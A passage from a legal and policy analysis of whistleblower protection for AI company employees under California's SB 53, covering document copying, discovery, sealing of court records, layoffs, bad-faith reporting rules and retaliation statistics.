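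Employees who took fewer documents have fared better in court. In a fraud case against the medical device company Masimo, the whistleblowers took only documents relevant to the alleged fraud, and the judge found nothing wrongful in it (Federal Bar Association, 2016). Crowell & Moring's *Court dismisses counterclaim against FCA whistleblower for disclosing confidential information* describes an employee who disclosed one spreadsheet of patient information to support his claim that his company, LifeWatch, was illegally sending heart-monitoring work to India. LifeWatch sued him for breach of confidentiality, and a federal judge in Illinois dismissed its claim. Other courts have let such claims proceed, according to Daily Journal's *What confidential documents may a whistleblower take*.

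These last three employees had an advantage over the engineer because they sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government and requires them to give the government their evidence. SB 53 protects reports but doesn't require anyone to hand over documents. California courts have also been strict. In 1997 an appeals court upheld an order requiring former employees of the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro to return papers they had taken to support discrimination claims, because they could have sought the papers through discovery.

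### One evaluation report, or a bulk download

Suppose the engineer sends the Attorney General a copy of one evaluation report that she opened as part of her work. The report shows that nobody ran the biological weapons test. Another employee downloads several shared folders and gives everything to a lawyer. The folders contain the same report, the model's training code and thousands of unrelated messages.

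| Question | One report | Bulk download |
|---|---|---|
| How did she get it? | In her normal work | By collecting whole folders |
| Who received it? | An official named in SB 53 | Her lawyer |
| Is it relevant? | It documents the violation | A few files are |
| How sensitive is it? | Confidential, perhaps with hazardous details | Code that a competitor could use |
| Was there another way? | She could describe it and let the state ask for it | She could list the files and request them in discovery |
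| Is the copying likely to be protected? | Probably | Probably not |

Copying the single report still carries some risk, because the company could say that it dismissed the engineer for copying a document and would have accepted a spoken warning. Her best reply is that a right to disclose information includes the document that contains it. A court took that view in a fraud case summarized by Berger Montague (2017), a law firm that represents whistleblowers, reasoning that an employer cannot hold an employee liable for giving the government documents that the law lets her give. The engineer would improve her position by removing anything the Attorney General didn't need, such as the prompts that got dangerous answers from the model.

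SB 53's burden of proof also helps her, since the company must prove that it would have dismissed her for the copying alone. That will be difficult to prove if her colleagues regularly sent similar reports to their personal laptops and kept their jobs. The company would have a much better case if it had dismissed other people for the same breach.

The bulk download looks like Cafasso's. Some of the code may be relevant, for example if it shows that someone switched off a safety monitor, but that would justify taking only a few files. The employee's earlier warning to her manager would still be a protected disclosure, but the company now has an independent reason to dismiss her, one that most juries would accept.

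### What copying can cost

An employer may discover the copying only after it has dismissed the employee. After the Nashville Banner newspaper company dismissed Christine McKennon, she sued for age discrimination and admitted under questioning that she had copied confidential financial documents as "insurance". In 1995 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the copying did not defeat her claim. But if an employer proves that it would have fired an employee for the copying alone, the employee generally cannot get the job back, and compensation for lost pay stops on the day the employer found out. California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2014.

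An employee who earns $300,000 a year and is out of work for 18 months would have a claim for $450,000 in lost salary. If the company learns of the copying six months after dismissing her, the rule reduces that claim to $150,000.

Employees who take files can also be prosecuted, though this is rarer. Ivonne Saavedra, a clerk for a New Jersey school board, sued the board over discrimination and working conditions. Prosecutors alleged that she had taken 367 confidential student records, 69 of them originals. Her lawyer gave copies to the board during discovery, the board told the county prosecutor, and a grand jury indicted her for theft and official misconduct. In *State v. Ivonne Saavedra* (2015), the Supreme Court of New Jersey let the prosecution continue, though she could still argue at trial that she had taken the records under a claim of right. The court added that its decision for Quinlan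 "did not endorse self-help". Only public servants can commit official misconduct, but private employees can be prosecuted for theft of trade secrets, which is a federal crime.

### What can a lawsuit force a company to hand over?

In a California court, a plaintiff can demand documents ten days after she serves her lawsuit, and the company normally has 30 days to respond. She can ask for material that is relevant to the subject of the case and is either admissible or likely to lead to admissible evidence. In federal court, the material must be relevant to a particular claim or defense, and the request must be proportional, which depends on factors such as the importance of the issue, the money at stake and the burden on the company. California judges can likewise cut back a request whose burden outweighs its likely benefit.

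The engineer would have a strong claim to her personnel file, the emails in which managers discussed her warning, and records of how the company treated colleagues with similar performance. The company must prove that it would have dismissed her even without the warning, so it could hardly argue that the records about colleagues are irrelevant. She would have a weak claim to the training code or to safety tests she never mentioned.

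Cafasso's lawsuit shows how a judge can enforce that boundary. Her complaint identified 37 inventions, and she sought discovery about 110 others. After the judge refused, she proposed a 733-page complaint, which the Ninth Circuit found would have got around the limit. Her fraud claim also had to contain specific allegations, a requirement that exists partly to stop people from suing as "a pretext for the discovery of unknown wrongs". That requirement does not apply to ordinary retaliation claims, so an SB 53 plaintiff can reach discovery more easily than Cafasso could have with a properly drafted fraud complaint.

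In California, if the company shows that a document contains a trade secret, the plaintiff must show that she needs it to prove an important part of her case. The judge can also issue a protective order, which limits who may see the documents and forbids using them outside the lawsuit. The strictest orders allow only lawyers and independent experts to read them. An engineer might therefore never see a report that her lawyers obtained. If she passed protected material to a journalist, she would risk punishment for contempt.

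The company can withhold privileged documents, but it must usually list them in a privilege log, which gives details such as each document's date, author, recipients and general subject. The engineer can use the log to challenge doubtful claims of privilege. The log can also be informative in itself, for example if it shows that managers wrote to the legal department about her the morning after her warning.

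In discovery, the company can also ask the employee for every company document she holds, which is how Curtiss-Wright and the school board learned what their employees had taken. A judge ordered Niswander to provide records about her counseling and her marriages, because she had blamed personal difficulties for lapses in her work. The judge limited who could see them, but the prospect of handing over such records would deter many people from suing merely to look through a company's files.

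The more realistic form of misuse is suing to pressure a developer to settle. The developer may have to search years of messages and pay lawyers to review them. Under SB 53, only a successful employee can recover legal fees, so a developer could win and still have to pay its own, though judges can punish frivolous lawsuits.

### Would SB 53's confidential filings come out?

SB 53 exempts covered employees' warnings from public records requests. According to the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it also exempts critical safety incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. Large developers send the state these summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Companies that redact a document they publish must keep the unredacted information for five years, which would cover a trial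 two or three years after a dismissal.

The engineer's lawyers can ask the company for its copies of these filings in discovery, even though the filings are exempt from public records requests. California's Public Records Act leaves litigants' discovery rights unchanged, and SB 53 creates no privilege for the filings. Getting them from the state would be harder, because California law lets officials resist disclosing information they received in confidence, and SB 53 restricts access to the reports on internal use to staff who need to know.

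Whether a judge would order the company to produce a filing depends on what the engineer reported. If she warned that the company had concealed an incident, the incident report, or proof that none exists, is central to her case. If she reported one skipped test, she has little claim to risk summaries about other models. Whether her belief was reasonable depends on what she knew at the time, so a confidential assessment she never saw is only indirect evidence on that question.

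A company could narrow discovery further by conceding that the employee's belief was reasonable. That would remove the main reason for examining its safety work and leave a dispute about why it dismissed her. Her lawyers could argue that a manager who had read an assessment confirming her warning had a stronger motive to silence her. A judge might accept that argument for the assessments that managers had read, but probably not for the rest.

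### When the documents reach the court file

A protective order governs documents that the parties exchange. Once someone files them with the court, a different rule applies, because the public has a right to see court records. In *Ashker et al v. Schwarzenegger et al*, a judge in the Northern District of California noted that a party cannot justify sealing a document simply by showing that a protective order covers it.

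The rule matters for emergency relief, where an employee may file her best evidence within weeks. Owners suing over an alleged defect in Chrysler vehicles asked for a preliminary injunction, and both sides filed confidential documents under seal. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group outside the lawsuit, asked the judge to unseal them. In *Ctr for Auto Safety v Chrysler* (2016), the Ninth Circuit decided that Chrysler needed "compelling reasons" for secrecy, a stricter test than the "good cause" it had relied on. FCA US, as Chrysler was then called, argued in its petition to the Supreme Court that this standard left protective orders without "any meaningful effect". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

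AI developers could still keep much secret, since protecting a trade secret can be a compelling reason to seal court records. Details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard should also qualify, but an embarrassing email or a missed deadline would not. California's state courts, where most SB 53 cases against San Francisco companies would probably stay, likewise require an overriding interest and a narrow sealing order, although they exempt papers filed only for discovery disputes.

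A lawsuit could therefore make public some safety records that SB 53 does not. A judge would first have to find each document relevant, and the company could ask to seal the parts whose release would cause harm.

### Has this happened at an AI company?

No court appears to have decided an AI case in which an employee claimed whistleblower protection and was accused of taking files. Such a dispute could exist in arbitration or under seal, where the public would not see it.

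The nearest example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024 over an alleged leak. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent the board a memo criticizing the company's security, and had shared a planning document on safety with three outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. By his account, the company told him that the memo was a major reason it fired him rather than giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that raising concerns had led to his departure. SB 53 would not have protected him for sharing the document, because it does not cover disclosures to outside researchers. It might have protected the memo if the memo concerned a danger or violation the law covers. OpenAI would then have had to prove that it would have fired him for sharing the document even if he had not sent the memo.

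The AI industry's lawsuits over files have mostly concerned competitors. xAI claimed in August 2025 that a former researcher, Xuechen Li, had admitted taking secrets about its Grok model to bring to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) describes Apple's claim, not yet proven in court, that a former employee kept using its network storage after joining OpenAI and downloaded dozens of files.

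A third case may involve reprisal. X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, fired the engineer Yao Yue after she criticized him online, and later accused her of taking 6 million lines of code to start her own business. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (2025) mentions no whistleblower claim. None of the three cases shows how a judge would treat a safety report given to a regulator.

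### Security against proof

Employers want a rule that they can apply before they discipline someone. Proskauer's *New Jersey Supreme Court leaves employers with little protection* (2010) called the test in Quinlan's case "murky", and a company does have to guess how a judge will weigh the test's factors. The uncertainty is more serious for an AI developer than for an insurer. A developer that sees a large download cannot tell whether the employee is preparing a complaint, moving to a competitor or working for a foreign government, and it has to cut off her access in any case.

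Employees respond that few of them can prove retaliation without documents, and that the company holds nearly all of those documents. Cafasso lost her retaliation claim because she could not show that the executive who eliminated her job knew of her complaints. Eleven gigabytes of technical files did not help her show this. She needed evidence of what managers had told him, which discovery is meant to provide. But discovery can produce only documents that still exist when the lawsuit begins, and an employee who seeks emergency relief must persuade a judge before receiving any through discovery.

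An employee's fear that the company will destroy evidence can justify steps to preserve it, but that doesn't mean she can keep a private copy. The engineer can write down the title, date and location of each document, and her lawyer can send the company a letter demanding that it keep them. California lets someone who expects to sue ask a court to preserve evidence before she files, but she can't use that procedure to find out whether she has a claim. After New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report dangers through a confidential portal, an article on Mondaq advised AI companies that they might already have to preserve documents if they could reasonably expect an investigation.

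These steps protect evidence only if the company is willing to keep it. If the engineer sees a colleague deleting the test log, a letter from her lawyer the next week will come too late. Copying that one log and giving it to the Attorney General would then meet even the Ninth Circuit's standard of reasonable necessity, but she would be safer if SB 53 expressly permitted it.

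## Can a safety report protect a worker from a layoff?

An employee who expects to lose her job has a reason to report a danger she might otherwise have kept to herself. If the company then dismisses her, she can call the dismissal retaliation and make the company justify it to a judge. Employers object that employees can therefore use whistleblower protection to guard against an ordinary layoff, as long as they find something to report in time.

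### Who makes the objection?

The U.S. Supreme Court raised the risk of misuse in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013). Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, imagined a worker who knows she is about to be fired for poor performance, makes an unfounded discrimination complaint to forestall it, and alleges retaliation when she is dismissed. He used the example to justify the strict burden of proof that workers bear in retaliation claims under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the majority was driven by "a zeal to reduce the number of retaliation claims".

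SB 53 would be much more favorable to Kennedy's worker, because she would only have to show that retaliation contributed to her dismissal. Employers' lawyers at Fisher Phillips made Kennedy's argument against the 2017 law that SB 53 takes its emergency relief from, and CalChamber complained that orders under that law would be too easy to get. CalChamber and two technology trade groups opposed SB 53's whistleblower rules, complaining mainly that they were vague. Vagueness makes the layoff problem worse, because a company that can't tell which reports qualify will hesitate to dismiss anyone who has made a report.

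The objection is stronger for AI companies than Kennedy's example suggests, because even a true report can be used to avoid a layoff. Safety teams work to release dates, so at almost any time a team member can probably name a test that is late or incomplete, and she can choose when to report it. A manager who must cut four people from a team of twelve may then keep her to avoid a lawsuit and lay off a colleague who reported nothing.

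The same objection applies more strongly to AB 2021, a 2026 California bill to protect people who report privacy violations. Nearly every company handles personal data, and privacy rules are detailed enough that employees in many jobs could find a plausible breach. By contrast, SB 53's protection for reports of danger covers a small group of people at a few companies.

It is hard to tell how much the objection has influenced Congress. The text of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act lists sponsors from both parties, including the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Although Senator Chuck Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, the Senate sent his bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had written to that committee's chairman,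 Bill Cassidy, to support the bill.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to get around the committee by asking for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets any single senator block a bill, as CBS News explained in a report on another bill, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Grassley's bill did not pass. The Legal 500 reported the attempt without naming an objector or giving grounds for the objection, so the failure is not evidence that senators were worried about layoffs. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, one of which may have been Grassley's.

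### One layoff in three sequences

Suppose a frontier developer in San Francisco cuts 60 jobs, including that of a covered employee who tests models for dangerous abilities. In March, she correctly tells her manager and the Attorney General that the company skipped a weapons test it had promised in its safety framework.

California requires 60 days' notice when an employer with at least 75 workers at a site lays off 50 or more of them within 30 days. In each version of the example, the company sends notices on 1 April and the jobs end on 31 May, and only the order of events in March changes.

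| Date | List before report | Report before layoff plan | Report between plan and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Directors approve 60 job cuts | Evaluator reports the skipped test | Directors approve 60 job cuts |
| 16 March | Managers finish the list, which includes her | Directors approve 60 job cuts | Evaluator reports the skipped test |
| 23 March | Evaluator reports the skipped test | Managers finish the list, which includes her | Managers finish the list, which includes her |
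| 1 April | Notices go out | Notices go out | Notices go out |
| 31 May | Jobs end | Jobs end | Jobs end |

### When the list came first

If the managers chose the evaluator for layoff on 16 March and she reported on 23 March, her claim should fail at the first stage, because her report could not have caused a decision made a week earlier.

The leading case is *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001). Shirley Breeden sued her employer, the school district, on 1 April 1997, claiming that it had punished her for complaining about a sexual remark. On 10 April her supervisor told a union official that she was considering transferring Breeden. The district received the lawsuit the next day and transferred Breeden in May. A federal appeals court thought the timing was enough to send the case to trial.

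The Supreme Court disagreed without hearing oral argument. It held that an employer that learns of a lawsuit does not have to suspend a transfer it was already planning. Going ahead with a plan that was "not yet definitively determined" was "no evidence whatever of causality". The supervisor had only been thinking about the transfer, so the ruling protects employers whose plans are still at an early stage.

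*Breeden* interprets Title VII, so it doesn't bind a California court applying SB 53. But its reasoning is about evidence, and a state judge would have little reason to reject it. If a company can produce a layoff list dated 16 March that names the worker, it has strong evidence that the worker's 23 March report didn't cause the layoff.

The employer must still prove when it drew up the layoff list, and a file's metadata can contradict the claimed date, as happened with Bio-Rad's review of Sanford Wadler. A layoff list usually leaves more evidence than a performance review, because managers, finance staff and lawyers exchange drafts. If the only copy is an undated spreadsheet on one manager's laptop, the evaluator's lawyers will ask a computer expert to examine it.

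She could also win if the list changed after her report. Managers often argue over names until the last moment. Suppose that between 16 March and 1 April the company took eight people off the list because their managers asked to keep them, and that the evaluator's manager drafted the same request for her but deleted it after reading her report. Her name was on the list before she reported, but the report helped to keep it there. To prove this, she would need the draft or a colleague who knew about it, and she would probably get neither before discovery.

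California's 90-day presumption of retaliation applies to claims under section 1102.5, so an accountant who reported the same breach of the framework on 23 March would start with the presumption in her favor. The company would respond with the dated list. If it had no such list, timing alone could get her case past the first stage. The objection is therefore somewhat stronger against the general law than against SB 53's own rule.

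### When the report came first

If the evaluator reported on 2 March and the directors approved the layoff two weeks later, the timing supports her claim. She still has to show that the report contributed to her selection, and the size of the layoff affects how much the timing proves.

Suppose her manager had to cut four of twelve evaluators with similar records, and jurors think there was a 20 percent chance that he wanted to punish her for the report. In 100 such cases, he would choose her deliberately in 20 and by chance in about 27 of the other 80. Retaliation would explain 20 of the 47 cases in which she lost her job, or 43 percent, which is less than she needs. If he had to cut only one of the twelve, he would choose her by chance in about 7 cases, and retaliation would explain 20 out of 27, or roughly 75 percent. Being selected for a large layoff is therefore weak evidence of retaliation,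 while being the only person laid off is strong evidence.

A larger layoff thus makes a report less useful as insurance, unless the employee has other evidence, such as a manager's message calling her disloyal or a sudden drop in her ratings after 2 March. Reporting anonymously would weaken her claim, because a manager who doesn't know who reported the skipped test cannot have picked her for doing it. An opportunist therefore has to make sure that her managers know she made the report, which an honest employee may prefer to hide from them.

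If she passes the first stage, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have chosen her anyway. Whether it can depends on how it chose whom to lay off. Suppose it ranked 300 people in the affected departments by their last two annual ratings and decided to lay off the lowest 60. If she was 45th from the bottom, the ranking proves that her report made no difference. If she was 75th, at least one person with worse ratings kept their job, and the company has to explain why.

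The company's defense is weakest when managers used their judgment to choose among people with similar records. If it cut four of twelve equally qualified evaluators, each had a one-in-three chance of selection. If the company can't explain why it picked the one who had filed a report, it can hardly show a high probability that it would have picked her without the report. A company that did not retaliate could therefore lose, even to an evaluator who reported only to protect herself.

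UBS told jurors that it had cut Trevor Murray's job as part of wider layoffs after financial losses. The jury still found for Murray, but the Second Circuit later threw out the verdict.

A company can reduce its legal risk by choosing layoff criteria that a report cannot affect. German employers generally have to weigh length of service, age, dependants and severe disability when choosing among comparable employees, and many assign points for each. A report changes none of these, so a points table strongly helps to rebut the presumption of retaliation in the EU whistleblower directive. American AI companies mostly want to keep their best performers, whatever their age or seniority, and accept more legal risk to do so.

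A company that has a program rank its staff for layoffs may still struggle to argue that no human grudge was involved. California's new No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, requires human involvement when employers use automated systems in decisions to dismiss, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). The person who reviews the ranking may have read the evaluator's report.

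### When the company had a budget but no names

The third sequence is probably the most common, since companies usually decide how much to save before they decide whom to dismiss, and rumors start in between. An employee who hears on 9 March that 60 jobs will go can file a safety report on 16 March, a week before managers settle the list.

*Breeden* helps the company only in part. The company decided to cut 60 jobs before the evaluator made her report, so she can't plausibly claim that it invented the layoff to get rid of her. But it chose the names after the report, and must defend that choice as if the report had preceded the whole layoff. Its position is much stronger if the directors fixed the selection criteria on 2 March, when they set the number of jobs.

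It would be hard to protect this employee less without also hurting honest ones. Kennedy's worker and a sincere engineer who speaks up before the company dismantles her team might send the same message on the same day. The engineer may have the most reason to speak at that moment, because laying off safety staff can make a danger worse. If the company dismisses the only person who knows that a test is missing, the test might never be run.

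A precautionary report also becomes less useful as time passes. In *Breeden*, the Supreme Court noted that when judges infer retaliation from timing alone, they require the events to be "very close", and it cited cases in which three or four months was too long. An employee who reported in March would get little help from the timing if the next layoff came in September. She would have to keep finding things to report, and she would need reasonable cause for each report.

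### Does the notice period help her?

The 60-day notice gives the evaluator an unusual advantage over a worker dismissed on the spot. She can ask a judge for an order in April, while she is still at work, so the order would keep things as they are rather than force the company to take her back.

The company might reply that no violation "has occurred" until her job ends on 31 May. *Romano v. Rockwell International* (1996) offers some support. In that case, California's Supreme Court held that the time for suing over a dismissal runs from the last day of work, not from the day the employer announces it. The evaluator can persuasively answer that a notice sent because of her report harms her on the day she receives it, and that the deadline rule in *Romano* exists to stop people from losing claims by waiting.

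Under federal law, the time limit starts earlier. In *Delaware State College v. Ricks* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a teacher's time to complain of discrimination ran from the day the college told him of its decision, even though he kept working for another year. If the federal AI bill became law with the 90-day limit from the aviation procedure, an evaluator with a notice dated 1 April would probably have to complain by 30 June, only 30 days after her last day at work.

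An employee who first reports after receiving her layoff notice can't use the report to save her job, since the company had already decided to lay her off. SB 53 would still protect her from retaliation for the report, such as ending her job early. Because she has less to fear than before, reports made in those 60 days may be among the most candid that a regulator receives, and assuming that they are made in bad faith would be a mistake.

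During layoffs, American employers commonly offer severance pay in exchange for a signed agreement that gives up legal claims and sometimes restricts what the employee may say. Grassley's office cited AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for his bill. Supporters of whistleblower laws therefore think companies can use layoffs to buy silence, while employers think layoffs lead staff to invent complaints.

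Most such disputes probably end in a settlement. Suppose the company offers the evaluator four months' salary, or $100,000 on pay of $300,000 a year. If she reported the skipped test before the managers chose whom to lay off, her lawyer can point out that a lawsuit would cost the company more than its offer and ask for $250,000. The company may pay even if it did nothing wrong. If it does, she still loses her job, but because of the report she leaves with more money than colleagues on the same list, who get the standard offer.

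Blank Rome reports that California's SB 951, one of 13 AI laws that Governor Newsom signed at the end of September 2026, requires employers to give detailed notice when AI tools lead to job displacement. An AI developer that replaced evaluators with its own agents would have to say so in writing. If it later told a judge that it had dismissed an evaluator for poor performance, the evaluator could use the notice to dispute that claim.

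### Can a company lay off someone who has an order?

The layoff objection is hardest to answer at the emergency relief stage. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated, and a 43 percent chance that it did might well be enough. An evaluator who reported before managers made the layoff list could therefore win a temporary order on facts that would not be enough to win at trial.

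A company with a dated layoff list can usually prevent this by filing the list and the selection criteria with a sworn statement from the person who prepared them. If the judge sees that the worker's name was on the list a week before her report, the judge has no reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. A company that kept its records should be able to file these documents within days, but it may have only a day's notice of the hearing.

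Once an order is in force, SB 53's exception for unrelated "conduct" causes a different problem. If a judge orders the company on 20 April to keep the evaluator, and the company closes its entire San Francisco testing group in June, the exception doesn't appear to apply, because nobody in the group has done anything wrong.

The sentence refers to disciplining or terminating an employee "for" conduct, and an employer disciplines people for what they have done. It therefore doesn't support the argument a company might make that "conduct" includes the company's own, so that any unrelated business decision qualifies. A company could also argue that the sentence only gives an example of what an order doesn't restrict, since a law against retaliation was never meant to forbid a dismissal unrelated to the report. That argument is more persuasive given the law's purpose, but a manager who relied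 on it without asking the judge would risk punishment for contempt.

The wording of the order matters more than the exception. If the order forbids the company to dismiss the evaluator "because of her March report," the company can still include her in a real layoff in June, though it may have to prove that the layoff was real. If the order requires the company to "continue her employment," the company can't simply include her and should go back to the judge. Under section 533 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, the judge can change or end an injunction if the facts have materially changed, as they surely would if a whole department closed.

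The gap therefore delays the company and leaves it paying legal fees and the evaluator's compensation until the judge rules. At the pay used in the earlier examples, about $67,000 a month in salary and shares, a six-week wait would cost roughly $100,000. A large developer could absorb that, but it would be harder on a small one that is closing a department because it has run out of money. Legislators could close the gap by extending the exception to layoffs "decided without regard to the report" and requiring the employer to prove that a layoff qualifies. An employee would lose little, since she could still challenge a layoff that the company had designed to remove her.

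### Would a penalty for bad faith help?

Lawmakers have tried several ways to discourage abuse of whistleblower laws. Most target false reports or hopeless lawsuits, and the case of the evaluator, whose report was true, involves neither.

SB 53 filters reports mainly by requiring reasonable belief. *Breeden* shows that such a requirement can be effective, because the Supreme Court also rejected the employee's claim on the ground that no reasonable person could have thought a single remark broke the law. The requirement excludes an employee who reports a rumor the week before a layoff, but not one who knew of a real problem and waited to report it until a layoff was near.

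Requiring a reasonable belief also discourages some honest people, since an evaluator can't be sure that a judge will find her fear of a catastrophe reasonable. The federal bill has the same requirement, although Luskin describes its standard as good faith in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. A good-faith test is looser, so in a layoff it would also protect workers who had made careless reports.

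New York instead makes the lawsuit risky. Under section 740, a judge may order an employee to pay the employer's legal fees if her action was "without basis in law or in fact". This is a high bar, so an employee who loses a close case should not have to pay. The rule applies only to the lawsuit, so nobody owes fees for having warned a regulator.

Even so, the rule could frighten honest people. If the company's defense cost $300,000, the evaluator would be risking a year's salary on a judge's opinion of her case while she had no income. Few people who have just lost a job will read the case law closely enough to learn that judges seldom order reasonable claimants to pay. Lawyers will, and the rule probably does most of its good by leading them to turn away the weakest cases.

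The aviation procedure that the federal bill would use caps an employee's liability for a frivolous or bad-faith complaint at $1,000. That sum would not deter an opportunist or an honest employee when the possible award is $900,000 in double back pay. The penalty mostly records that the department thought the complaint was abusive.

Article 23(2) of the EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to penalize people who knowingly report false information, and to provide compensation for the damage they cause. This is the best targeted of these measures because it does not penalize honest mistakes, and the directive's preamble states that a reporter's motives should not affect her protection. Some countries have gone further. German law also makes reporters liable for damage caused by grossly negligent false reports. An engineer who raises an alarm based on incomplete data, as engineers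 in this field often must, could worry that a court would later find her grossly negligent.

### The British experience

Britain has experimented more than most countries with filtering whistleblowing claims by motive and subject. Its 1998 law protected workers who reported a breach of "any legal obligation". In a 2001 case involving the contractor Sodexho, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this included the employer's obligations under the worker's own contract. A worker in a private dispute over pay or hours could then present it as whistleblowing, which, unlike ordinary unfair dismissal, offered uncapped compensation and the right to claim from the first day of the job.

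Parliament responded by requiring, from June 2013, that a worker reasonably believe the disclosure is "in the public interest". The Court of Appeal interpreted this phrase in 2017 in the case of Mohamed Nurmohamed, a director at the estate agency Chestertons. He had complained that the company was misstating its accounts to pay less commission, which affected him and about 100 other senior managers. The court held that a complaint could be in the public interest even if the worker also had a personal stake, depending on factors such as how many people the wrongdoing affected and how serious it was. It added that the public interest need not be the worker's main motive.

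The public interest test works reasonably well against the problem it was written for. It would do almost nothing about layoffs at AI companies, because a report that a developer skipped a weapons test is in the public interest no matter who makes it or when. SB 53 doesn't need such a test either, because a quarrel about an evaluator's own bonus is not a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act.

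The 2013 reform also removed British law's requirement that a worker make her disclosure in good faith to be protected. Under the old rule, a Derbyshire worker named Mrs. Street, employed at a center for unemployed people, lost her case after accusing her manager of fraud. The tribunal accepted that she reasonably believed the accusation, but found that she had acted out of personal antagonism. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2004. The case is a warning because such a rule lets an employer who dismisses a whistleblower defend itself by showing that she disliked her boss, as people often do after watching a manager ignore a danger for months.

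Parliament replaced the rule with a smaller penalty. A worker who reports in bad faith keeps her claim, but the tribunal may reduce her compensation by up to 25 percent. A similar rule in California would cover opportunists whom the other safeguards miss, because it would apply even when the report was true. But it would also give employers a reason to question every whistleblower about her motives, and discovery would expand to cover her job applications, her messages to friends and what she had heard about the layoff.

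That would sacrifice a lot for a small gain. If the report is true, the Attorney General learns about the skipped test whether the evaluator wanted to protect the public or her salary. The burden on the company depends mainly on whether it can show how it chose the 60 people, and it can prepare that evidence before anyone makes a report. Removing protection from employees who report after a layoff begins would be worse, because companies could keep a standing list of likely dismissals and punish anyone on it for speaking.

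## How common are retaliation and unfounded claims?

Safeguards against bad-faith reports also discourage some honest ones, so it matters how often companies punish honest employees and how often employees bring weak or tactical claims. Researchers have studied known whistleblowers, and governments count the complaints they receive. Nobody can calculate a general rate of retaliation without knowing how many employees raise a concern at work, and neither source covers them all.

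### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker usually spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, reading interviews, press reports and academic work to establish the whistleblower's motives and what happened afterwards.

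Of these 30 whistleblowers, 17 clearly suffered retaliation and the evidence on three others was unclear, so the rate was between 57 and 67 percent. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 percent and harassed 27 to 37 percent, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half the group, but it helped at least 17 percent.

At least 13 of the 30 whistleblowers (43 percent) feared retaliation but reported anyway. A study like this cannot count people who stayed silent out of fear, because it includes only those who reported.

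The retaliation figure is not a general rate either. The 30 cases were drawn at random, but from lists of famous whistleblowers. Losing a job or receiving threats helps make a whistleblower newsworthy, while an engineer whose manager thanks her and runs the missing test is unlikely to become famous, so the sample probably overstates how often retaliation happens. At least 83 percent of the group also eventually reported to someone outside the organization, which employers tend to resent more than a complaint to a manager. Even a random sample of 30 from all whistleblowers would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

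Beri and Baker studied 30 cases in which the report succeeded. They found signs of a moral motive in at least 87 percent of the cases and of a grudge in at least a third, so some people had both. A grudge is therefore poor evidence that a report is false. Some of these people could have lost their protection under Britain's old good-faith rule, as Mrs. Street did.

### People who sued over fraud

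A much larger sample comes from lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which gives successful whistleblowers part of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used court papers to identify about 1,600 employees who had brought such lawsuits. The employees alleged firing in more than a third of cases, harassment in about 16 percent, threats in about 10 percent and demotion in about 6 percent. Only 21 percent reported no retaliation.

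These are one side's allegations, made by people whose disputes with their employers were serious enough that they sued. Dey and colleagues cite earlier research on an even smaller group, 17 employees who exposed corporate fraud. Of these, 82 percent lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

Dey and colleagues also used public records to check what later happened to up to 1,168 whistleblowers. They compared each one with someone of the same gender and similar age who had held a similar job at the same company. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the gap lasted at least ten years. The researchers seem to have estimated income from the median for each person's neighborhood, so the figure is approximate. They found no meaningful difference in divorces or legal trouble. Among 89 people whose careers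 they could trace online, 52 percent moved to a job at least as good as the one they had left.

These losses are much less severe than the famous cases suggest. The average whistleblower in the study could also expect a reward of about $140,000, which more than covers 20 years of the income gap. SB 53 offers no reward, so an employee of an AI company with a similar loss would have to sue the company to recover it.

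### What happens to complaints at the Labor Department

The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles retaliation complaints under 25 federal laws, and would probably also investigate complaints under the federal AI bill. In fiscal year 2025 it received 14,125 complaints, opened cases on 3,352 and completed 3,245 investigations. Its budget request to Congress gives these totals but not the outcomes. In May 2026, the latest year shown on OSHA's *Data and Statistics* page was still fiscal 2023.

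The table gives the outcomes for that year. It also gives six years of outcomes under Sarbanes-Oxley, the closest model for the AI bill.

| Outcome | All laws, fiscal 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, fiscal 2018 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Found to have merit | 23 (0.6%) | 9 (1.1%) |
| Settled | 509 (13.9%) | 32 (4.0%) |
| "Settled other" | 359 (9.8%) | 124 (15.4%) |
| Dismissed | 2,154 (59.0%) | 466 (58.0%) |
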